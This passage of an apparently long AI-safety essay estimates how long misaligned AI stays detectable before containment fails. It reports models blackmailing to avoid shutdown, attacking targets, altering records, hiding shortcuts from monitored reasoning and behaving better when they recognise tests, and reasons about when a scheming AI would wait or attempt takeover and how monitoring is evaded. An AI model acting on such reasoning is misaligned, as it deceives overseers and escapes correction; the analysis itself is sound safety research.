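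Creating realistic test conditions is an even harder problem than finding time. Anthropic can't let a possibly faulty model access strangers' computers to see whether it attacks them, so it built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, the lower rate doesn't establish how much of the problem was fixed. Their rate on the real internet could be close to zero, or it could be 30%.

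AISI had the same difficulty when it replayed its own July incident. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. AISI had contained the incident within an hour of the alert, but more than two months later it still couldn't tell from the evidence whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognising tests.

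### Can AI speed up repair?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is direct evidence that AI can do part of the work of correcting misalignment, though methods for small models may not carry over to frontier ones.

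It was important that each failure had a score. With a score, an agent can propose a change, train the model, measure the result and try again, without anyone having to judge whether the idea is promising. Many copies can test different ideas at once. Better models should make this loop faster, at least while there is enough computing power for the experiments.

Judgement matters much more when no such score exists. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so the best result was only modest evidence of skill. In Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below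 it. Models had become much better at coding without becoming better at choosing safety research. The test is small, and the human estimate suggests that even a good judge would not score 100%.

Anthropic's researchers had a repeatable test for blackmail, so they could check each attempted fix against it. The Jerusalem Post reports that in tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, for instance by threatening to expose a fictional executive's affair to avoid being shut down. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the researchers traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and the company says newer models no longer do it. But when researchers looked beyond the original scenarios, Anthropic published cases the blackmail test would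 not have revealed, in which agents altered records, hid code changes, mislabelled transcripts and coached a person acting for them.

AI can also help find unknown faults by reviewing transcripts at a scale no human team could, such as 481 million. But someone still has to specify what the reviewing model should look for, and a biased account of events can mislead it. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Its live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

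Suppose a fault takes three months to detect and one month each to diagnose, repair and verify. The total lag is six months, or 1.7 doublings at 3.6 months per doubling. If AI makes the last three steps ten times as fast but doesn't speed up detection, the lag falls to 3.3 months. But if AI also halves the doubling time to 1.8 months, 3.3 months is 1.8 doublings, slightly more than before. For a fault that an existing test catches immediately, the same changes cut the lag from 0.8 doublings to less than 0.2.

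After each incident, developers can write new tests for the fault it revealed. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, similar to the conditions behind its own break-ins. The company could find that fault in a future model in days instead of months, provided the model behaves the same way in the test as outside it.

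## What if AI systems learn to hide misalignment first?

The window calculations assume that once misaligned systems can fail in a recognisable way, they keep doing so until the window closes. But visible failures might stop earlier if AI systems become good at deception, and at judging their chances of success, before they can defeat containment. They could then behave well through the last part of the window and try something serious only when it would probably work.

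Suppose this happens at a capability level $H$, somewhere between the opening level $O$ and the closing level $K$. The window then has a visible part and a quiet part:

$$W = T\log_2\frac{H}{O} + T\log_2\frac{K}{H}.$$

In the main example, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, setting $H$ at 40 hours gives about 16 months of visible failures followed by seven quiet months. If $H$ is below $O$, the whole window is quiet. During the quiet period, observed incidents would become rarer, as they would if safety work were succeeding.

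### The ordering argument

The case for a quiet period involves three abilities that could all improve gradually: deceiving people, knowing whether a takeover attempt would succeed, and carrying one out. If AI systems develop the first two before the third, the first takeover attempt would probably succeed, because no system would try until it was likely to win. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability or a narrow gap between detectable misalignment and uncontainable AI, so it would hold even if Christiano was right in 2020 that the gap is wide.

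Supporters of the argument compare the situation to a mutiny. Sailors planning one keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, so the captain may never see a failed mutiny, even though discontent has grown steadily for months.

The argument is stronger if most AI systems are copies or close descendants of one model. Misaligned systems with the same aim could wait together, and there might be no AI with different aims to expose them.

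The main reply is that people can learn that AI systems deceive them without a failed takeover. Humans often commit fraud for gains much smaller than world domination, and an AI might do the same. An AI that wanted money might trick a chief executive into handing it over and get caught a week later. A deceptive system may also be bad at hiding its deception, or a researcher may find convincing evidence of its aim before it acts.

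Supporters answer that people would shut down any system they caught, so a system with long-term aims should avoid small frauds too. That seems right, but a system with a short-term aim loses little if people shut it down after it achieves that aim. The agents behind the July hack were trying to get a passing score on a test, and waiting for years would not have helped them get it.

One researcher who made this reply estimated the chances of different kinds of warnings, assuming that progress is continuous and that developers haven't solved the problem by the time capable systems are doing a lot of work. The researcher gave a 95% chance of warnings with minor damage, 90% for acts comparable to crimes, 60% for major harm, and 20% for a failed takeover. The hacks of 2026 already fit the second category.

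Both sides therefore consider a failed takeover unlikely. They disagree more about whether lesser failures will make people much more cautious. The 2026 incidents support the reply for current systems, but they don't show that more capable systems will keep failing visibly. The record also leaves out any undetected deception.

### Why some systems might act too early

AI systems can misjudge their chances of taking over, and the most overconfident ones will tend to act first. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 10% chance of success, systems act only if they think the chance is at least 90%, and one system in 50 overestimates the chance by enough to act. With 100 independent systems, there is an 87% chance that at least one acts, and its attempt will probably fail.

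However, copies of one model would probably make the same misjudgement. If the 100 systems are copies of five models, the chance that at least one acts falls to about 10%. Overconfidence is therefore much more likely to produce a warning when there are many different models.

If monitoring lets developers block nearly every attempt by weak systems, the first attempt to get through will probably come from a stronger system with a better chance of success. The blocked attempts can still serve as warnings, but only if somebody works out what the systems were trying to do.

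Rivals also make waiting costly. Suppose an AI's chance of defeating human control after waiting for time $t$ is $P(t)$, and that it would then have to compete with other AI systems for what it wants. If there are $N(t)$ equally strong contenders, including itself, its overall chance of success is

$$S(t) = \frac{P(t)}{N(t)}.$$

If $P$ starts at 1% and doubles every six months, it reaches 100% after 40 months. If the number of contenders starts at one and doubles every year, there are ten by then, so waiting raises the AI's overall chance from 1% to 10%. But if the number doubles every three months, waiting a year cuts the overall chance from 1% to 0.25%, and the AI does best by acting immediately. The less a system can improve its position by waiting, the more reason it has to try at once.

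The rival might be the AI's own successor. A model that expects its developer to replace it in two or three months with a version that has different aims can't wait years to act. Rivals might also warn people about each other, either to win trust or to remove a competitor.

These arguments all depend on the systems having different aims. Developers often train a new model with much the same process as the last one, and a misaligned system that helps to build its successor might pass on its own aim. It would then lose nothing by being replaced. But developers also train systems differently for different tasks, which could give them different aims. This uncertainty about how similar AI systems will be affects the argument for waiting and both arguments for early attempts.

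### EleutherAI's model of oversight

In August 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a mathematical model of the race between misbehaviour and oversight. The model divides the AI labour that goes into building more AI into cooperative labour, which helps people oversee and correct later systems, and uncooperative labour. EleutherAI defines behaviour as uncooperative if a sufficiently mature later audit would flag it and it tends to produce successors with the same tendency. EleutherAI counts behaviour task by task, so a single AI system can be uncooperative 5% of the time.

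Uncooperative labour comes from two sources. One is existing uncooperative labour, which can reproduce itself, for example by shaping the training of the next model. The other is "leakage", the uncooperative labour that people and cooperative AI produce by accident when they build systems they don't fully understand. Leakage only adds to uncooperative labour, because mistakes rarely make a system more cooperative.

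Let $q$ be the uncooperative share of AI labour and $h$ the amount of human labour divided by the amount of AI labour. If people and cooperative AI have the same leakage rate $k$, uncooperative production is

$$F_u = (1-f)\,\bigl[k(1-q+h)+uq\bigr],$$

where $u$ is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and $f$ is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have learned to fix. The share $q$ then moves towards the uncooperative part of total new production $F$:

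$$q' = \gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F}-q\right).$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones.

Developers can fix only what they have noticed. The model therefore tracks a stock of monitoring methods, $m$, and a stock of things that make misbehaviour hard to see, $e$. The fraction of misbehaviour that monitoring covers is

$$c = \frac{m}{m+e}.$$

With EleutherAI's central values, the two stocks change at approximately these rates:

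$$m' = \frac{1-q+h}{F}-m, \qquad e' = 1+\frac{2q}{F}-e.$$

People and cooperative AI add to monitoring. Uncooperative AI adds to evasion, and each unit of its labour counts double because EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative AI has more to lose from getting caught. The 1 in the equation for $e'$ represents the growing difficulty of observing larger and more complex systems, even if nobody is hiding anything. The final term in each equation dilutes the stock as AI labour grows, so monitoring has to keep expanding to stay level.

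The primes mean change per unit of growth in AI labour, not per month. If $A$ is the amount of AI labour and $A_0$ its starting amount, the model's clock is

$$\sigma = \ln\frac{A}{A_0}.$$

One doubling of AI labour moves the clock forward by 0.69. Faster progress speeds up cooperative and uncooperative labour by the same factor, which cancels out of their shares. Fast and slow takeoffs therefore follow the same path. We need the doubling time only to convert the results into dates.

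### Results on the central path

EleutherAI starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5%, based on published tests of OpenAI and Google models, and guesses that monitoring covers half of what happens. That puts the true uncooperative share at 5%. It sets leakage at 6.2% and assumes that uncooperative labour reproduces itself just as well as cooperative labour.

AI labour starts at a fifth of human labour and doubles every five months, so it equals human labour after about a year. About 1.4 years after that, when AI labour is ten times human labour, the uncooperative share passes 10%, EleutherAI's somewhat arbitrary threshold for high risk. The share eventually settles near 25%.

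The equations show why it stops there. With a 25% share, monitoring covers about 34% of misbehaviour and developers can fix about 19%. Uncooperative production is then

$$0.81\times(0.062\times0.75+0.25)\approx0.24.$$

Total production is 0.96, slightly below 1 because some fixes discard work, and 0.24 is a quarter of that. By this point most of the uncooperative labour comes from reproduction, whereas today most of it comes from leakage. The observed rate would have risen from 2.5% to about 8.5%, an obvious change but smaller than the fivefold rise in the true share.

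EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain numbers. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. In the runs that ended above 20%, the share crossed 20% a median of about 1.4 years after AI labour equalled human labour. A quarter of those runs crossed it within five months.

The starting point may already be out of date. In the model, AI labour equals human labour when AI doubles the pace of AI research. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast gives an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times the historical rate, which would put AI labour at Anthropic at about 70% of human labour. The central path from that level reaches the 10% line in about 19 months, or mid-2028, at five months per doubling.

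The share would stay below 10% if monitoring were about three times as large relative to AI development as a whole. At a 10% share, that would raise the fraction of misbehaviour covered from about 43% to 70%. Fixing known problems about six times as fast would also keep the share below 10%, but with sharply diminishing returns. Even extremely fast repair leaves the share at about 8%, because nobody can fix a problem that monitoring has missed. The share would also stay below 10% if leakage were half the estimate, or if uncooperative labour reproduced itself about 30% less well than cooperative labour.

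### How much the observed rate reveals

EleutherAI tested a simple rule that checks whether the observed misbehaviour rate is above its starting level of 2.5% when AI labour equals human labour. The chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60% if the rate is at or below that level, and falls to 29% if it is above. The same test separates the outcomes much better when AI labour is five times human labour, with a 79% chance of a good outcome if the rate is at or below 2.5% and 22% if it is above.

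These figures imply that only about one run in five looks reassuring at the earlier date, and that around two-thirds of the runs that end well look worrying then. A rising rate is therefore weak evidence of disaster. A low rate is no better than moderately good news, because for every good path EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely.

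EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated introduction to the model, addresses the objection that uncooperative AI would hide until it was too late. It replies that people will get some information unless the AI can hide perfectly. In the model, uncooperative labour must exist for a while before it can build up ways to avoid monitoring, so some misbehaviour is visible before then.

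This contradicts the ordering argument, which is that a system could finish training already good at deception, because deception draws on general abilities that developers were trying to improve anyway. EleutherAI's equations also don't include a system that chooses to wait. The model is useful for estimating how quickly ordinary monitoring might fall behind, but its prediction of visible warnings follows partly from its assumptions, so it isn't strong evidence against a quiet period.

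### Comparison with *AI 2027*

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a system called Agent-3 supervises the training of Agent-4, which turns out to be working against its developers. Agent-3 is not working against them, but it is honest only about things its training could check. By EleutherAI's reading, effective AI labour grows about sevenfold (2.8 doublings) between the two systems, in four to six months. That is one doubling every 1.4 to 2.1 months. A six-month response lag would use up the whole interval.

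Such an abrupt change should be detectable. Suppose monitoring catches only a tenth of misbehaviour, and the uncooperative share jumps from 25% to nearly 100%. The observed rate would rise from 2.5% to almost 10% before the new systems had time to get better at evading detection. EleutherAI calls this a hump in the observed rate. In *AI 2027*, monitoring tools also flag Agent-4, so both accounts include a warning signal.

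EleutherAI holds the leakage rate constant, while the scenario implies that it rises sharply with Agent-4 and later falls as the developers become more careful. To represent Agent-4, EleutherAI raised the rate from 6.2% to 90%. Keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10% then required about 30 times as much monitoring and a repair rate 30 times as high.

EleutherAI estimates that in the version of the story where the developers recover, they slow AI progress to about a tenth of its former pace and invest perhaps ten times as much in safety. With diminishing returns, ten times the investment might yield about three times the results. Combined with the slower pace, that gives roughly the required factor of 30. EleutherAI calls the match surprising and concedes that its numbers are already at the limit of what a piece of fiction can support.

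A gradual failure could be much harder to see. EleutherAI constructed a path on which 40% of AI labour is already uncooperative but monitoring catches only 7% of it. These figures also fit today's observed rate, and the path ends in near-total takeover without an obvious signal beforehand. EleutherAI included it for contrast and considers 7% implausibly low, since its own lower limit for the share caught is 30%.

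### Weak points in the model

The 25% result depends heavily on assuming that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that most misbehaviour today does not, but expects this to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share ends up near 1.5%, which could change the central forecast from high risk to low risk.

Several other important numbers are close to guesses. EleutherAI has no direct measurement of the share of misbehaviour that monitoring misses. It estimated 30% to 90%, based on artificial monitoring tests and on how often organisations detect their own hackers. It gave evasion a twofold advantage but saw no strong reason why it shouldn't be tenfold.

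The model also holds leakage and the repair rate constant and leaves out false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate how much work stricter monitoring would block or cause to be redone. It assumes that nobody changes policy, however bad the evidence gets, which probably makes the worst paths too pessimistic. When EleutherAI let leakage and reproduction fluctuate, however, the fraction of good outcomes fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, because the lasting damage a brief lapse can do outweighs the small gain from a brief improvement.

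EleutherAI doesn't trust the model's dynamics much once uncooperative AIs exceed roughly 10% of the population, because they might start to sabotage or capture the cooperative ones. The model is therefore more useful for estimating when oversight starts to deteriorate than when the window closes.

### When training hides the evidence

Misalignment can go undetected for a time even if the system has no plan to hide it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes models' written reasoning as a great help to safety researchers. But that reasoning is useful only while it reflects what the model is doing, and training can make it less accurate.

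Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a good score) also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

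If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who watched only for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so it's fairly likely that the penalty caused the change. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give this accidental episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

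This run is direct evidence that visible misbehaviour can fall while actual misbehaviour rises, although it was a single small run and cheating on training tasks is very different from planning an escape. EleutherAI's equations leave out the possibility that a developer's attempt to fix misbehaviour makes it harder to detect. A company under pressure to show fewer incidents could make the same mistake on a much larger model.

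Researchers can also be late to measure an ability that matters for monitoring. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, treats two abilities as prerequisites for scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing an aim the developer doesn't share. They are situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about one's own circumstances, and stealth, the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. A model that fails tests of these abilities very likely can't scheme successfully, and the paper argues that this applies to the Gemini models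 current at the time.

This kind of reassurance becomes outdated as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra and newer Claude models showed more awareness of being tested than their predecessors, and Fable 5.2 showed more than the smaller models trained alongside it. These are only a few comparisons, and a model that says it is in a test may be guessing, but the results are consistent.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it thinks the situation is real and in 2% when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 11%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 90% of its tests, they measure 3.8%. The measured rate has fallen by about two-thirds, although the successor is just as dangerous in use.

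Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions after recognising a simulation, but might have behaved better against real targets. A test score can therefore overstate or understate the danger. Understatement is the bigger problem for the warning window, because people are less likely to investigate a low score.

### Testing old models again

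EleutherAI's most practical suggestion is to keep old models, the tools used to audit them and records of their work, and to retest the models with newer methods. An old model can't learn to avoid an audit that didn't exist when its developer trained it. If the original audit found misbehaviour in 2.5% of tasks, and successive newer audits find 4%, then 4.8%, then 5%, the true rate is probably close to 5% and the original audit caught about half.

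Some evidence suggests that audits miss misbehaviour. EleutherAI compared Anthropic's published results and found that newer versions of the auditing tool Petri tended to give the same old models worse scores. Anthropic also changed the AI models that judged the results each time, so part of the difference may come from stricter judging. The scores haven't yet levelled off, so nobody knows how much misbehaviour the audits still miss.

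Retesting only provides information about earlier models. If the scores took a year to level off, and the task length that frontier models can handle doubled every 3.6 months, that length would have grown about tenfold (3.3 doublings) in the meantime. Retesting might reveal that a quiet period had begun, but in the example above the quiet part of the window lasts only seven months. To reduce this problem, EleutherAI suggests that companies use older, better-understood systems to build new AI and save their newest models for other work.

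## Which assumptions change the estimate most?

Four inputs determine the usable window: the capability gap, the length of the first doubling, the shrink ratio and the response lag. Nobody knows any of them well. A sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time and records how much the window changes.

### Changing one input at a time

A central case assumes a gap of six doublings, a first doubling of five months, a shrink ratio of 0.9 and a lag of three months. The six doublings then take as long as (1 − 0.9⁶) / (1 − 0.9) = 4.69 doublings of the original length, which makes the window 23.4 months. Subtracting the lag leaves 20.4 months.

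The ranges in the table are illustrative. If the window opens at two-hour tasks, three doublings lead to 16 hours and ten lead to about 2,000 hours, or a working year. The doubling times are METR's November figure and its long-run trend. A six-month lag is roughly the time between OpenAI's agents setting up their message board and the company's November release, if that release counts as the correction.

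| Input | Range | Central value | Usable window | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 3 to 10 doublings | 6 | 10.6 to 29.6 months | 19.0 months |
| First doubling | 3.6 to 7 months | 5 | 13.9 to 29.8 months | 15.9 months |
| Shrink ratio | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 15.4 to 27.0 months | 11.6 months |
| Response lag | 1 to 6 months | 3 | 22.4 to 17.4 months | 5.0 months |

The gap changes the estimate most, mainly because it is so uncertain. Its highest value is 3.3 times its lowest, compared with 1.9 times for the first doubling time. A 10% cut to the gap would shorten the estimate by 1.7 months, less than the 2.3 months from a 10% cut to the first doubling time.

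The ranking of assumptions also depends on the central case. With a shrink ratio of 0.8, widening the gap from three doublings to ten adds only ten months because later doublings are much shorter, and the first doubling time matters more than the gap. With no shrinking, the same widening adds 35 months. The shrink ratio changes the window by less than three months over three doublings, but by 28 months over ten.

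The lag seems to matter little unless the window is short. With a gap of three doublings, a first doubling of 3.6 months and a shrink ratio of 0.8, the window is 8.8 months. Cutting the lag from six months to one raises the usable time from 2.8 months to 7.8.

The top of the gap's range could also be lowered, because Cotra argues that very long tasks may mostly be bundles of shorter ones. People can usually split a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks, though a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide. If every very long task could be split up, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, and the doublings beyond 80 hours would take almost no time. A ten-doubling gap that starts at two hours would then behave like a gap of 5.3 doublings, and the usable window would fall from almost 30 months to about 18.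 Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting up a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

### Combining the extremes

The usable window ranges from about 3 months, with all four inputs at their least favourable values, to 69 months, with all four at their most favourable.

Both results require every input to be extreme in the same direction, whereas many mixtures of inputs give intermediate results. For example, a ten-doubling gap with a first doubling of 3.6 months gives 20.4 months, the same as the central case. The low, central and high values of each input make 81 combinations, of which four leave less than six months and four leave more than four years. The median is 18 months.

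If the inputs are independent and each input's three values are equally likely, each extreme has a probability of one in 81. If each central value is twice as likely as either alternative, the probability drops to one in 256.

The inputs are probably not independent, though, because automated research could both shorten the current doubling and make each later one shorter than the last. Cotra wrote in November that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If the first doubling and the shrink ratio always moved together, and the lag stayed independent, the chance of the three-month case would triple to one in 27.

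Automated research may also speed up repair. Consider a gap of six doublings. If automation is weak, with every doubling taking seven months and a repair lag of six months, the usable window is 36 months. If automation is strong, with a first doubling of 3.6 months, each later doubling taking 0.8 times as long as the one before, and a repair lag of one month, the usable window is 12 months. Faster repair lengthens the window by five months, but this only partly offsets the 29 months lost to faster progress.

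The three-month case combines the fastest progress with the slowest repair. That combination is a real possibility, because AI seems much better at fixing faults that researchers can score than at finding unknown ones. If strong automation always brought fast repair, the three-month case couldn't happen, and the full range would run from about 8 months to 64. Automation might also make the gap grow or shrink, since it can both strengthen defences and make people more dependent on AI.

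### How wrong have forecasters been?

In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Her median implied a doubling every 5.3 months, slightly faster than the long-run trend.

By early March, after METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that their time horizon would be over 100 hours by then, which would require it to double at least every 2.8 months.

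The November figure of about 40 hours lies between her two guesses, 0.7 doublings above the January median and 1.3 below the March guess, with about a month of the year left. The comparison is rough because the figure comes from a different set of tasks. She was too cautious in January and may have overcorrected in March. In the central case, replacing the 5.3-month doubling time implied by her January median with METR's November figure shortens the usable window by about eight months, from 21.8 to 13.9.

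Many other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

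Todd predicted faster AI progress than most forecasters. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

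METR's horizon at 80% success can be converted into months of warning, unlike benchmark percentages. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. If they made their forecasts in August 2025, when Todd joined the forecasting panel, they expected the rise to take 16 months and it took about eight. Progress twice as fast as expected would halve the central window and cut the usable part from 20.4 months to 8.7. That loss of nearly 12 months is about as large as the total change from varying the shrink ratio.

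Todd blames two mistakes for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small early gains. On the kind of curve these benchmarks follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes, which is a reason not to overcompensate now. Someone who already uses the 3.6-month doubling time and then shortens it because past forecasts were too slow may be counting the same evidence twice.

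Forecasts can also be too fast. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. METR estimated that GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. *AI 2027* predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

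An error in a published curve can change how accurate a forecast appears. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. If progress in the central case ran at about 75% of the expected pace, as it did for *AI 2027* as a whole, the central case's window would be almost eight months longer.

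Past errors of this kind were therefore worth roughly eight to 12 months. Most of them made the window look longer than it was.

### The objection that the numbers are too precise

Nobody has defined the capability at which containment fails, so a formula that turns it into "20.4 months" looks more scientific than it is. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a broader form of this objection. Measuring how fast AI improves requires an interval scale, on which every point is the same amount of improvement, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a small increase in score might reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

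Time horizons have this weakness too. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a different set of machine-learning tasks and uses AI models to estimate how long a human would take. It finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, close to METR's figures, but estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 38 hours, compared with METR's estimate of about 12. Adjusting the human times to match the author's own estimates for three tasks raises the doubling time to 5.7 months and shortens the horizons by a factor of roughly three to eight.

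In the central case, the longer doubling time adds four months to the window. A three- to eightfold error in only one of the two levels would change the gap by 1.6 to 3 doublings, which could shorten the window by as much as ten months.

The formula requires only an estimate of how long each doubling will take, so it can still be used if some doublings add more ability than others. A shrink ratio can represent some of that unevenness. Nguyen and Fithian found that a tenfold increase in task length was much easier for AI in one part of METR's range than in another. This makes past doubling times a poorer guide to future ones, though the sum is still meaningful.

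The arithmetic can also reveal inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone expects a usable window of three years, a first doubling of five months and a three-month lag. If every doubling takes the same time, the gap must be 7.8 doublings. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last, the gap must be more than 14. If each takes 0.8 times as long, no gap is wide enough, because the doublings can never add up to more than 25 months. This person has to give up either the three-year window or the strong acceleration, and can work that out without knowing exactly where containment fails.

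The objection to the decimals is right, because the central case supports nothing more precise than "a bit under two years". Planning around a particular month would be a mistake. The ranking is also partly subjective, since it depends on how wide a range someone gives each input. If someone were sure that the gap is between five and seven doublings, varying it across that range would move the estimate by only 5.6 months, barely more than the lag does. But Naam found that switching from benchmark tasks to work inside AI companies can move a horizon by five doublings, so choosing such a narrow range would take a lot of confidence.

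### Which measurement would help most

Another way to rank the inputs is to suppose researchers learn that one equals its central value while the other three stay as uncertain as before.

| Input pinned down | Shortest usable window | Longest usable window | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 69 months | 66 months |
| Response lag | 6 months | 67 months | 61 months |
| First doubling | 6 months | 49 months | 43 months |
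| Shrink ratio | 4 months | 45 months | 41 months |
| Capability gap | 7 months | 41 months | 34 months |

Knowing the size of the gap would cut the estimate's range roughly in half. The shrink ratio has the second-largest effect, but the evidence about it may arrive too late. If the first doubling takes five months, three doublings take 15 months at a constant pace and 13.6 months if each takes 0.9 times as long as the one before. That difference of about 10% is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's January doubling time, roughly 20% either way. After six doublings the difference is 6.6 months and much easier to detect, but in the central case the window has closed by then.

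Measurement isn't getting easier, as Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their November update. Publishing the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment could help narrow the shrink ratio without another year's wait.

The estimate of the gap lacks a value for the closing level, which contests on isolated networks between AI systems and skilled defenders could help measure. Researchers should include older and weaker models, because the useful result is how quickly the defenders' failure rate rises with the time horizon.

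Suppose defenders fail in one contest in a thousand against a model with a 10-hour horizon, and one in a hundred against a model with a 40-hour horizon. Two doublings of the horizon then multiply the odds of failure by about ten. If that trend continued, defenders would have an even chance of failing at a horizon of about 640 hours, which is 8.3 doublings above a two-hour opening level. Someone who considers a 10% chance of failure too high would put the closing level at about 170 hours, or 6.4 doublings.

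Measuring failure rates that low would take thousands of contests, and a straight extrapolation might be wrong. But even a rough answer would help. If contests showed only that the gap was between six and nine doublings, the swing it causes in the central case would fall from 19 months to seven.
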